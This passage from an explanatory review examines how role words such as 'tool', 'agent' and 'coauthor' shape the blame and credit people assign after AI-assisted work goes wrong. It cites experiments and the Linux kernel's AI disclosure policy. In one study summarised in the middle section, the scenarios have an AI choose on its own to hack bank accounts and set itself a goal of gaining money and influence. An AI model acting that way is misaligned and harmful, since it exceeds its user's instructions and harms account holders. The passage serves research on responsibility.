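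*Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought* (Petersen, 2025), the first author's later doctoral dissertation at the same university, found that agentive wording can increase the responsibility people assign to an AI for both good and bad outcomes. Eye-tracking also showed that such wording makes verbs that normally need a living subject easier to process when the subject is an AI. These findings strengthen the claim about blame for the AI, though they come from the same laboratory. The dissertation's abstract does not mention any reduction in blame for companies. It describes readers who already see AI as human-like as especially susceptible. In the "Dr. A.I." experiment, however, a questionnaire about such beliefs did not help predict participants' ratings.

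### Null results from other laboratories

A Vanderbilt University study, *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, used a similar story in which an adviser on a healthcare platform gives incorrect medical advice that costs a user money. Participants read about an AI adviser described in human-like terms, an AI adviser described in mechanical terms, or a human adviser. The wording used to describe the AI had no significant effect on blame, but participants blamed human advisers significantly less than AI advisers.

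Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a much larger test. They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions each, with the same content. The edits changed two things that people often conflate. The first is the verb, so that a model "thinks about" a problem in one version and "processes" it in the other. The second is the AI's role in the sentence, so that either a model "performs a task" or people use it to perform one. A sentence about the budget report could vary in the same two ways.

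| | Human-like verb | Neutral verb |
|---|---|---|
| AI as the doer | "The AI wrote the report" | "The AI produced the report" |
| AI as an instrument | "We used AI to write the report" | "We used AI to produce the report" |

Between January and May 2026, 718 American adults without a computing background each read seven or eight pages in one of the two styles. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI from most to least responsible in short cases where the use of AI led to harm. In one case, which closely resembles the charity's problem, a business sends a customer an AI-drafted report with serious mistakes that nobody noticed, and the customer loses a large amount of money.

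The style made almost no difference. In the published averages, the change in the AI's rank differed between the two groups by only about a hundredth of a place on the three-place scale. Hou and colleagues analysed this with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The results for the AI's rank were 7.3 times as probable if the style had no effect as they were if shifts of around a quarter of a place were typical. The figures were 6.4 for the developer and 6.7 for the user. By convention, a factor between 3 and 10 counts as moderate evidence, in this case for no effect. For language models alone, the evidence about the AI's rank was inconclusive (2.8).

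There are two reasons not to read this as a refutation of Petersen and Almor. Ranking can miss changes in blame, because a person could blame the AI twice as much and still rank it last. Everyone also read the same wording in the harm cases, so the study tests whether earlier reading carries over into later judgments, not whether the description of an incident affects blame for that incident.

The remaining weakness is the control condition. Another 97 people read alarming articles about catastrophic AI risks, to show that a single session could change minds. The articles changed their views of AI's effect on society and of safety testing, but not, detectably, how they ranked the three parties. Judgments of responsibility may be hard to change by this method, whatever people read.

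Whether earlier wording affects later blame still matters for disclosure, because the board reads the cover page before anyone knows about the duplicated grant. If seven pages about models that "think" and "decide" don't affect later judgments of fault, a single agentive phrase on a cover may not affect them much either. An email explaining the error is closer to the tablecloth and "Dr. A.I." stories because it describes the harmful event itself, so its wording probably has more influence on blame.

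### Perceived minds and the scapegoat argument

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center's priority list for Covid vaccines left out almost all of its resident physicians but included some administrators and remote workers. Only 7 of the more than 1,300 residents received doses. The centre's leaders apologised and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms". Minjoo Joo, a social psychologist, opens *It's the AI's fault, not mine* with this case to illustrate the common fear that people in charge will use AI as a scapegoat.

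*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), published before ChatGPT's release, warned of an "accountability shift", in which people who see intent and identity in a language system hold the system responsible instead of its developers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the warning and adds that people may demand punishment for the software itself, such as deleting a "rogue" chatbot, and overlook the humans who control it.

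The argument holds only if human-like descriptions lead people to blame the AI more and, more importantly, if that extra blame reduces the blame on humans.

Joo tested both conditions in three studies of mind perception, the degree to which people see something as able to think, plan or feel. In the first study, 180 people read stories based on real events in which AI systems had done something wrong, such as labelling photographs of Black people as gorillas. They rated how much of a mind each system had and divided 100% of the responsibility between the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale, the AI's share rose by 3.8 percentage points and the company's fell by 3.0, while the programmer's and the government's shares did not reliably change. A larger share for the AI had to reduce someone else's, so the interesting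 result is that the company benefited. The study only measured a correlation, so people who already blamed the AI may have credited it with more of a mind to justify the blame.

In the second study, Joo gave some of the 163 participants a description of a plain AI program and others a description of "Tay", a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking and coffee, has a dog and loves Star Wars. These details raised perceived mind from 2.31 to 3.03 on the seven-point scale, which is still below the midpoint. This time participants rated each party's fault separately. The AI's rating rose by about two thirds of a point, but no other party's rating fell significantly, and blame for the humans also tended to rise.

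The third study again asked participants to divide 100% of the responsibility, this time for an AI showing violent videos to a three-year-old. Some read a plain description of the AI, while others read that it was called "Tony", played the guitar and "can make intentional decisions". Those who read about Tony gave the AI a larger share of the responsibility (d = 0.35) and the company a smaller one (d = −0.34). However, the study had only 101 participants, and both results were significant only on one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in one direction (p = 0.04 and 0.045). The usual two-tailed test would double those values and put both above 0.05.

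Blame on the AI rose in all three studies, but blame on the company fell only where people had to divide a fixed total of blame. Joo recognises this and urges caution. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024), which carries the publisher's press release, also explains the difference between the two measures clearly, but then quotes Joo as concluding that seeing AI as human-like "increases blame toward AI while reducing blame on human stakeholders". A reader who remembers only the quotation will think the scapegoat effect is better established than it is.

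The measure may not be the whole explanation, since the studies also used different stories and questions. The studies with a fixed total asked about "responsibility", while the one with separate ratings asked who was "at fault". No study asked both kinds of question about the same story. Still, the simplest reading is that describing an AI in human-like terms leads people to blame it too, without blaming the others less. Even in the human-like conditions, participants assigned more blame to the company than to the AI.

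It is also unclear how much of this depends on people attributing minds to AI. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) reports that people assigned responsibility to AI systems and robots while seeing them as largely unaware of their actions. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes earlier work in which people blamed a human-like robot for a failed task more than a machine-like one, but that experiment varied the robot's appearance. Joo's descriptions also went well beyond a typical cover page by including details such as hobbies, which a reader might not imagine from the words "AI assistant".

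A relative shift in blame can still matter if attention or money is limited. A news story has one headline, and a regulator may have staff for only one investigation. If the headline is about an "AI error", the company may escape scrutiny, even though readers would have judged it harshly if asked about its role.

### Who gains and loses when the AI becomes the artist

An earlier experiment on art found that the people around an AI don't all gain or lose together. In 2018, the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a machine-learning program, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. Christie's promoted it as the creation of an artificial intelligence. The money went to Obvious, the Paris collective that had selected and printed the image. None went to Robbie Barrat, a young programmer whose published code the collective appeared to have reused.

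In an experiment reported in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants read about a similar artwork, with the AI described either as a tool that a human artist used or as an artist itself. In some versions the work sold at a prestigious auction, and in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine. Participants judged how responsible the AI and several people were, then divided $400,000 in prize money or fines among the people but not the AI.

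When the AI was described as the artist, participants assigned more responsibility to it, less to the human artist and more to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. They also shifted money from the artist to the technologist. The pattern did not detectably differ between the sale and the fine, so this description reduced both the artist's credit and the artist's blame.

This is stronger evidence for the scapegoat argument than Joo's, because the artist's responsibility fell even though the shares did not have to add up to a fixed total. The 2021 warning was that developers would escape blame, but in this experiment the technologist's responsibility rose, while the artist who used the AI was held less responsible. Petersen and Almor's story had a company and its patients but no such user, which may be one reason the two experiments had different results for the people who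 build the system.

The descriptions again differed in more than wording. The AI artist took independent actions, while the tool did what a human directed, so participants may reasonably have concluded that the human had done less. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the human-like language or the independent behaviour caused the shift. In the charity's case, a board that reads "our AI employee prepared this report" might blame the software's supplier instead of the analyst, but it might do so because it believes the analyst did little of the work. If the analyst read every page, the phrase would have misled the board about what the analyst did as well as who was to blame.

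## How blame is divided when the AI advises, assists or acts alone

A role word also implies something about what the AI did, so a board member who blames the analyst less after reading "our AI employee" may be responding sensibly to a different account of what happened. To judge whether a role word distorts blame, we therefore need to know how people divide blame when the events themselves differ.

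### What "tool", "assistant" and "agent" imply

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) write in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* that definitions of moral responsibility generally combine causation, intention and knowledge. Control also matters. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) draw on a model by the psychologist Mark Alicke that separates three kinds of control. People control their behaviour if they act freely and on purpose. They have causal control if their action does much to bring about the outcome, and they control the outcome if they wanted and foresaw it. A burglar has all three, while a driver whose brakes fail without warning has little beyond causal control.

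Nobody wanted the duplicated grant, so blame for it depends mainly on foresight and control. Role words hint at both, and in ordinary English the hints are roughly these:

| | "Tool" | "Assistant" | "Agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | Carries out the user's action | Contributes to the user's action | Produces the result itself |
| Control | The user decides everything | The user accepts or rejects its help | It chooses how to reach a goal |
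| Foresight | Only the user can anticipate problems | It might be expected to point out problems | It should anticipate problems itself |
| Intention | None | Serves the user's aim | Pursues an aim |

These are connotations rather than measured effects. The same language model can also fit every column in one afternoon if it corrects a comma, suggests a heading, and then decides unprompted which ledgers to merge.

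Qi and colleagues propose a way to calculate blame in which the noun plays no part. They compare an action with an alternative, and count the action as blameworthy to the extent that it makes a bad outcome more likely:

blameworthiness = max(0, P(bad outcome | action taken) − P(bad outcome | alternative))

Suppose a double-counted grant appears in 6% of the reports that the model drafts and the analyst reads, but in only 2% of those the analyst compiles by hand. The blameworthiness of using the model is the difference, 0.04, which Qi and colleagues would reduce if the model also saved time or money. Calling the model an employee doesn't change either percentage. By this standard, a role word should change blame only if it gives readers a more accurate idea of what happened.

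### A warning system that people call a tool

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) tests an AI that only gives advice. In the study's story, a driver reaches a junction in bad visibility while a car with right of way approaches. The driver's car has an AI assistant, either active or inactive, that gives advice by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The story ends with a crash or a near miss. Each of 746 participants read one version and rated separately how far they agreed that the driver and the AI were responsible, from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree).

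The researchers set out two opposing predictions. Under the "agentive contribution" hypothesis, people see even a simple AI as a second agent that could have acted differently, so they assign it some responsibility and the driver less. Under the "mere tool" hypothesis, people assign the AI no responsibility and hold the driver just as responsible as without it, or even more so for being better informed.

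The results favoured the first prediction. When the cars crashed, the driver's responsibility rating was 28 points lower with an active assistant than with an inactive one, and the AI's was 47 points higher. When the driver avoided the crash, the driver's rating was 43 points lower with an active assistant and the AI's was 137 points higher.

A follow-up with 194 people replaced the AI with a warning system that had no AI in it, and used only the crash scenario. Longin and colleagues conclude that responsibility was no longer shared. This is clearly right about the device, whose rating did not rise when it was active. It is less clear for the driver, whose average rating still fell by 17 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 29. The researchers' main model did not show this fall, but the driver's rating fell by 28 points in the AI version, and the difference between the two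 falls could be due to chance. The experiments therefore give good evidence that people hold an AI warning system more responsible than a mechanical one, but weak evidence that the AI version does more to excuse the driver. Longin and colleagues also ran the two versions as separate studies, so they did not randomly assign people to one or the other.

Voice and vibration alerts produced almost identical ratings, although the researchers had thought that a speaking assistant might seem more like a person. They take this as a sign that the human connotations of the word "assistant" did not drive their results. But they used the word "assistant" for both kinds of alert. To test its effect, they would have had to call the same system an "AI tool" for some participants and an "AI assistant" for others.

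Participants also strongly agreed that the AI was a tool, whether or not it was active and whether or not the cars crashed. Longin and colleagues see a conflict here, since people don't normally hold tools responsible. For blame, the conflict is milder than it sounds. After a crash, the inactive AI scored 143 points below the driver, whose score could not exceed 100, so the AI's average was at most −43. The active AI scored 47 points higher, which puts its average at about 4 at most. On average, then, people did not clearly agree that the active AI was responsible for the crash, but only rejected the idea less firmly than they did for the inactive AI.

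By the same arithmetic, the active AI's average after a near miss is somewhere between 37 and 72, about level with the driver's. Here people did call the system a tool and hold it responsible in the same sitting. The two answers may be compatible, because "tool" describes what kind of thing the system is, while "responsible" can describe how much it contributed. That can't fully explain the answers, because ratings of praise followed the same pattern as ratings of causation. Still, the result suggests that an organisation can't rely on the word "tool" to stop readers from holding the AI responsible.

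The AI's responsibility was 86 points higher for a near miss than for a crash, while the driver's hardly changed. Longin and colleagues suggest that people see advisers as more in control when things go well, a bias that earlier research found with human advisers. A simpler explanation is that the warning may well have prevented a crash in the near-miss version of the story, but did not cause the crash in the other version. The charity's model, by contrast, put the duplicate into the table, so people might blame it more readily than they blamed the car's alert.

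### Who chose the harmful act

Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided. In their stories, an AI system used by millions hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank after an exchange with a user, Henry Brown. In one version, Brown tells it to make money by breaking into the bank. In another, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it chooses hacking on its own. In a third, he mentions his political ambitions, and the AI sets itself the goal of acquiring money and influence. Further experiments had an AI instruct Brown to do the hacking, or added a careless developer. British and American participants rated each party on separate scales from 0 to 100, with roughly 50 to 80 people per version.

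| Story | Human user: cause / blame / foreseeability | AI: cause / blame / foreseeability | Developer: cause / blame / foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 / 87 / 81 | 62 / 47 / 52 | – |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 / 50 / 42 | 80 / 74 / 69 | – |
| AI sets the goal and chooses hacking | 48 / 49 / 41 | 78 / 73 / 69 | – |
| AI orders the hacking, user does it | 84 / 87 / 76 | 56 / 57 / 65 | – |
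| AI asks for money, user chooses hacking | 93 / 94 / 81 | 27 / 26 / 32 | – |
| User orders the hacking, developer had ignored test results | 86 / 88 / 71 | 54 / 49 / 53 | 78 / 78 / 81 |
| User asks for money, developer had not tested properly | 38 / 36 / 25 | 73 / 68 / 61 | 82 / 82 / 62 |

When only one party, the user or the AI, chose the crime, participants blamed that party more. When one party ordered the crime and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more, whichever role the human had. They also blamed humans more than AIs for the same role. A user who ordered the hacking received 30 points more blame than an AI that did so, and the gap was between 20 and 40 points in all four such comparisons. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to autonomy. A person can refuse a criminal order, whereas people may think that an AI has little choice.

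Brown's intent changed between the stories along with the AI's autonomy. He is described as malicious in the version where he orders the hacking, but in the next version he wants nothing illegal. The fall in his blame from 87 to 50 could therefore reflect his innocence as much as the AI's independence. Making the AI still more independent by letting it set the goal as well made no detectable difference to anyone's ratings. These results are at best a rough guide to office mistakes like the duplicated grant, where nobody means any harm.

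Participants blamed the developer heavily despite its distance from the theft, giving it 78 points of blame when it had ignored worrying test results and 82 when it had failed to test the system properly. In the second case, adding the developer to the story lowered the user's blame from 50 to 36, even though the new version also had Brown leave the AI unsupervised while he went shopping. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story reduces the responsibility assigned to other humans but not to the AI. The evidence for that contrast is thin, because the AI's blame also fell by about five points, and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant. The developer was also negligent in both versions, so the experiment can't show how adding a careful developer would affect blame.

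The last experiment is the closest to a change of wording. It described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, and participants gave the two parts 70 and 79. The user had done the same thing as before, and because the scales were separate, blaming the two parts didn't require participants to blame the user less. An organisation that lists a model, a retrieval system and a checking program in its disclosure might therefore make the people involved look less responsible, even if it only wants to be thorough. Splitting the AI did not reduce blame for the user in this way when the user had ordered the crime.

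### When the AI absorbs blame

An earlier experiment, reported in *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020), found that AI could draw blame away from a person. Students discussed by text message which five of nine people should get a place on a lifeboat. Some used WhatsApp, and others used Google's Allo, a since-discontinued app that offered short AI-written replies to tap and send. The other person in the chat secretly worked for the researchers and followed a script, either agreeing with the student or blocking any agreement.

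Afterwards the students divided responsibility for the outcome into shares totaling 100%. When the discussion failed, they gave their partner 83.5% in the ordinary app and 64% in the one with AI. In successful discussions the partner's share was about 48% in both apps. The partner never used a suggested reply, so the AI wrote none of the partner's messages. The students who blamed the AI may have suspected otherwise, since the app didn't show which messages came from AI.

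This forced division makes the result hard to interpret. Students using WhatsApp could divide responsibility only between themselves and their partner, while those using Allo could also assign some to the AI. In the failed chats, the AI's average share works out at about 16%, and most of that had to come from the partner, who otherwise held the larger share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, addresses this problem by comparing how people divide fault before and after the AI is removed as an option.

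Hohenstein and Jung also measured trust in the partner on a separate scale, which had no such trade-off. Trust was higher with AI, whether the chat had failed or succeeded. But they compared two commercial apps with only about 25 students per group, and they suspect that the cheerful tone of the suggested replies made students more trusting.

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) offers another explanation for the drop in blame. It found that an AI label makes a message less informative about its sender's character, so a warm message helps the sender's reputation less and a cold one hurts it less. This would explain why the uncooperative partner received less blame, but not why students trusted the cooperative partner more when AI was present.

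### When the nearest human absorbs blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology by taking the blame for a failure over which the operator had limited control, much as the front of a car crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. Hohenstein and Jung took the phrase "moral crumple zone" from this argument and applied it to the opposite problem, in which the technology takes the blame for people.

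One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers mainly blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall. News coverage focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only further down that Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts.

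In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that running it had disabled the car's own automatic braking. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that, similarly, when a medical chatbot recommends unsafe drugs, the nurse assigned to check its advice takes the blame for missing the mistake.

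Elish also discusses a case in which the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are most likely to take the blame right after a sudden and highly publicised accident, if they had some visible chance to intervene and the machine appeared to work as designed.

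Elish's evidence is a few selected accidents and their press coverage, so it can't show how often this happens or how much readers blamed the operators. Whether the blame was misplaced is also a matter of judgment. The Air France pilots had enough information to save the aircraft, although Elish argues that years of relying on automation had left them badly prepared to act on that information.

### Which pattern to expect

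Some of the apparent conflict comes from different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had an AI's help with one who did not, and found that people held the driver with help less responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. Across four studies with 1,801 people, participants assigned more responsibility to the human whose partner was an AI. These findings are compatible, because a person who works with an AI may seem less responsible than someone who works alone but more responsible than someone who shares the work with a colleague. Much like Carro and Lagnado, Nyilasy and colleagues explain their result by perceived autonomy, meaning that people see the AI as having less freedom to choose.

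Blame also depends on what people are told. Carro and Lagnado spelled out what each party did and asked about each one. A reader of early news reports may learn only that an operator failed to press a button, and nobody asks that reader to rate the software company. A person is therefore most likely to take the blame when they formally had the final say and the account leaves out the designers and managers. The AI is most likely to take the blame when it is described as choosing the harmful step, or when people can assign it a share and the human's role is unclear.

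Even these expectations are uncertain. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites one driving experiment in which participants blamed the automated driver less when both it and a human made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

The charity's analyst resembles Elish's operators in being the last person to handle the report before it reached the board. But the analyst could easily have caught the duplicate, so blaming the analyst would not be an example of a moral crumple zone. The case would be closer to one if managers had given the analyst 200 reports to approve in a day and no access to the ledgers.

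### Role words that fit the facts

If the model had chosen which ledgers to merge and sent the report to the board without anyone reading it, "agent" would be a fair description, and "tool" would wrongly suggest that the analyst had directed every step. If the analyst had built the table and used the model only to tidy the captions, "our AI employee" would overstate the model's role. It is reasonable for an accurate word to shift blame, because the board has learned something true about who controlled the work. If the word is inaccurate, the shift is a mistake, and the organisation that chose the word is responsible for it.

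In the actual case the model drafted everything and the analyst read it all, and none of the three nouns conveys both facts. Two sentences could convey them: "An AI model drafted the text and tables. Our analyst read the draft but did not check the totals against the ledgers." A board that read this would know what the AI produced and what the analyst could have caught. If researchers then added "tool" for some readers and "agent" for others, any difference in blame between the two groups would be much easier to attribute to the noun.

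## Calling an AI a coauthor: credit, authorship and ownership

"Tool" and "assistant" describe what an AI did, but "coauthor" also gives it the status of an author, who gets public credit for a work and has to answer for it. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) summarises a widely used definition of authorship from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Under this definition, authors must contribute significantly to the conception of the work or the analysis of its data, draft the work or critically revise it, approve the published version, and take responsibility for all of it.

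The model that drafted the charity's budget report could arguably meet the first two conditions, since it analysed the spreadsheets and wrote the text. It can't meet the other two, because the board can't hold it accountable. "Coauthored with AI" therefore shares out the credit, while the analyst remains the only author who can answer for the duplicated grant. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, rejects AI authors because they lack accountability, according to Ryan, Abramov and colleagues, in *Can AI Be a Co-Author?*

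An organisation can record what an AI contributed without making it an author. The CRediT taxonomy is a standard list of research roles, such as writing the draft or supervising the study, that is used to show what each contributor did. Draxler and colleagues suggest adapting it to algorithms. An entry such as "first draft: language model" would show what the model did without implying that it takes responsibility for the draft.

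### How much credit a helper gets

In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues asked 602 people to imagine a writer producing a short novel with a high, medium or low level of help from either another person or an AI. Participants judged how far the writer and the helper each counted as the novel's author and as its creator, how responsible each was for it, and how important it was to disclose the help.

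Judgments of the human author depended on how much help the author had, but not on who or what provided it. About 300 people judged each kind of helper, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations, so any effect of the helper's identity on the author's ratings is probably small. However, participants gave human helpers more authorship, creatorship and responsibility than AI helpers that provided the same support. The author's ratings were no higher when the helper was an AI, so some of the credit seems to have gone to nobody. Participants also thought it more important to disclose a human's help than an AI's.

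Disclosing help gives the helper recognition and tells readers how the work came about. A human helper has a claim to recognition that an AI lacks, which may explain the result on disclosure, odd as it looks when so many rules single out AI. "Coauthor" is mainly a word of recognition, and that may be why it suits an AI badly even when the AI did most of the writing.

In research cited by *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), people assigning credit considered the type of contribution and who took the initiative, as well as the amount of help. By that standard, a model that suggested a new way to present the charity's reserves might deserve different credit from one that formatted a table on request. The board couldn't tell from the word "coauthor" which of these happened. The paper also argues that even a complete record of contributions can't settle who is responsible for harm, because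 responsibility depends on people's obligations in a particular setting.

### Signing text that feels like someone else's

People who write disclosures also have their own sense of whose text it is. In July 2022, Draxler and colleagues had 30 people each produce four postcards from an imagined trip to New York and post them on a blog-style website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves, and GPT-3, an early language model, generated the text for the other three. Depending on the postcard, participants could change up to 30 words, choose among three versions, or only accept the text as it was.

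Participants tended to say that all three AI-written postcards should belong to the AI. But in the website's blank box for the author's name, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for any given postcard, and most signed with their own names. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

Participants also rated how well four descriptions of the AI's role fitted each postcard, on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the typical ratings for two of the ways of working:

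| Description of the AI's role | Edited up to 30 words | Accepted the text unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| A tool the participant could control | 5 | 4 |
| A ghostwriter | 5 | 6.5 |
| The participant wrote and the AI assisted | 3 | 2 |
| The AI wrote and the participant assisted | 5.5 | 4 |

In both cases, the writers found it least accurate to say that the AI had assisted them. An analyst who changes a few sentences of an AI draft and then writes "with an AI assistant" on the cover is using that same description.

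In December 2022 the researchers ran a second study with 96 people. Each received two postcards and was told that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha the other, although GPT-3 had written both. This time participants picked the author from a menu that included their own name, "AI", "GPT-3", "Human" and "Sasha". For the postcard presented as the AI's, 71 (74%) credited the AI, compared with about a fifth in the first study. Draxler and colleagues point out that the menu showed people they could name an AI. This probably explains much of the increase, though the second study also made everyone credit a person and an AI in turn, which may have encouraged them to treat the two alike.

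When Sasha, the human ghostwriter, wrote the postcard, 79 people credited Sasha. The researchers conclude that writers credit AI significantly less often than people, but their statistics don't fit their counts. They used McNemar's test, which counts only participants who credited one ghostwriter and not the other. The test statistic is the squared difference between the number who credited only Sasha and the number who credited only the AI, divided by the sum of those two numbers. The difference is 8, so the sum is at least 8 and the statistic can't exceed 8, but the published figure is 31.92. Writers may well credit people more readily than software, but this study is weak evidence for it.

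Participants who saw no need to mark AI text often justified this by calling the AI a tool, and one compared it with using Word or Google Docs. Another wanted credit for human ghostwriters only, because a person is not a tool. A company that calls its AI a "tool" in staff guidance could unintentionally encourage staff to conclude that they don't need to disclose its use.

### Less credit, but the same blame

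Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, argue that people who use AI deserve less credit for good results but just as much blame for bad ones. In a passage that coauthor John Danaher quotes on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, they explain that people can deserve blame for harm they never intended if they were reckless or negligent. To deserve credit, people must do something more, such as making an effort or showing talent. AI removes much of the effort but leaves the duty to take care. If the model had found a $200,000 saving, the analyst would deserve little praise, but still deserves blame for missing the duplicate.

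The argument is strongest when using the AI takes almost no effort. An analyst who designs a good set of questions, rejects three bad drafts and checks every total has shown skill and deserves credit for it. The asymmetry therefore depends on how someone uses AI.

In 2023, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested whether the public judges this way. Their paper, *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, reports an experiment with 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who skims a blog post before publishing it. Robin either wrote the post by hand using information from the internet, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a model further trained on Robin's own writing. The post turned out to be either useful to many people or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit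 or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

In every country, Robin received more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one. Earp and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory but warn that credit and blame ratings may not be comparable. Another problem is that the same gap appeared when Robin used no AI. A better test is how credit and blame each changed when Robin used the standard model instead of writing by hand. This comparison is possible in only three countries because a programming error spoiled the handwritten condition in Singapore.

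| Country | Change in credit for the useful post | Change in blame for the harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −19 | +11 |
| United States | −25 | +5 (not significant) |
| China | −12 | −3 (not significant) |

Credit fell in all three countries, and blame did not clearly fall in any of them. Blame may still have fallen without the change being statistically significant, so it helps to compare the two changes directly. Credit fell further than blame even in China, where the two changes were closest. The gap there is about 9 points, or roughly two and a half standard errors, which would be unusual if the true changes were equal. This is good evidence that credit falls further than blame when someone barely reads what they publish.

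The British result differs from the theory's prediction of no change in blame. One possible reason is that people who write a post themselves already know what it says, so skimming it before publication is less careless than skimming a text they have never read.

Training the model on Robin's own writing restored much of the credit. Compared with the standard model, it raised credit by 14 to 18 points in the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore, with no reliable rise in China. Credit was still 4 to 7 points lower than for the handwritten post in all three countries with that comparison. Pooling the three, with more weight on the more precise estimates, gives a drop of about 6 points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 10). Earp and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they conclude that Robin got about as much credit as for writing by hand. Some participants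 explained their high ratings by saying that the output drew on Robin's earlier work, which supports the idea that credit depends on effort, including past effort.

This experiment varied how Robin worked but not what anyone called the AI. If the post's byline had been "by Robin and ChatGPT", Robin might have received the same blame, since Robin still chose to publish. As one American participant put it, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." But in the art experiment by Epstein and colleagues, describing the AI as the artist reduced both the credit and the blame given to the human artist. That AI acted independently, whereas Robin made the final decision. "Coauthor" falls between the two cases because it keeps the human's name on the work but presents the AI as a partner.

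No published experiment appears to have tested how the word "coauthor", compared with other role words, affects credit and blame. The closest is the experiment with the "AI collaboration" byline, but its main finding was about credibility. Claims that the word takes credit away from people, or excuses their mistakes, are therefore inferences from studies that changed the AI's behaviour or its share of the work.

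### Coauthors in software

Programmers have had to settle the question in their commit messages, the notes they attach when they save changes to a project. Lines at the end of a message can name whoever was involved. "Co-authored-by" puts an AI where a human partner would be named, while "Assisted-by" gives it a lesser role. What programmers are willing to write may depend on the AI tool as well as the rules. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) cites research in which developers' sense of ownership and willingness to disclose AI use varied with how autonomously the AI worked.

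In 2026, the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, adopted a policy that recorded contribution and responsibility on separate lines, whereas "coauthor" combines them. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), changes made with AI help were to carry an "Assisted-by" tag, but AI agents could not add "Signed-off-by", the line with which contributors certify that they may submit the code. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* explains that only humans can legally certify this. The person who submits the code must also review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

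At first the tag named the model and its version. Jonathan Corbet, a kernel developer, recalled two reasons for this on the project's mailing list in July 2026. If a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, developers could find the code it might have tainted, and if a model tended to produce certain security flaws, they could look for those. Corbet would not guess whether either use would ever be valuable.

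Other developers objected that the tag advertised proprietary products. A patch by Christian Brauner, which Corbet posted for comment that month, shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). In reply, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding what the model had done, such as design, code generation or tests. This addressed a complaint from David Hildenbrand, who reviews kernel code, that the tag showed whether a contributor had used AI but not how. Another developer on the Linux kernel mailing list asked how much help should trigger the tag, since one contributor might submit whatever a model produced from a single prompt, while another might carefully review a model's patch.

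Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement, arguing that the data were flawed and had no clear purpose. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected on the Linux kernel mailing list that the tag was already useful for many patches. By October, Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Only about 10% of 18,533 commits to the forthcoming version 7.3 carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it, so reviewers could infer very little from a missing tag.

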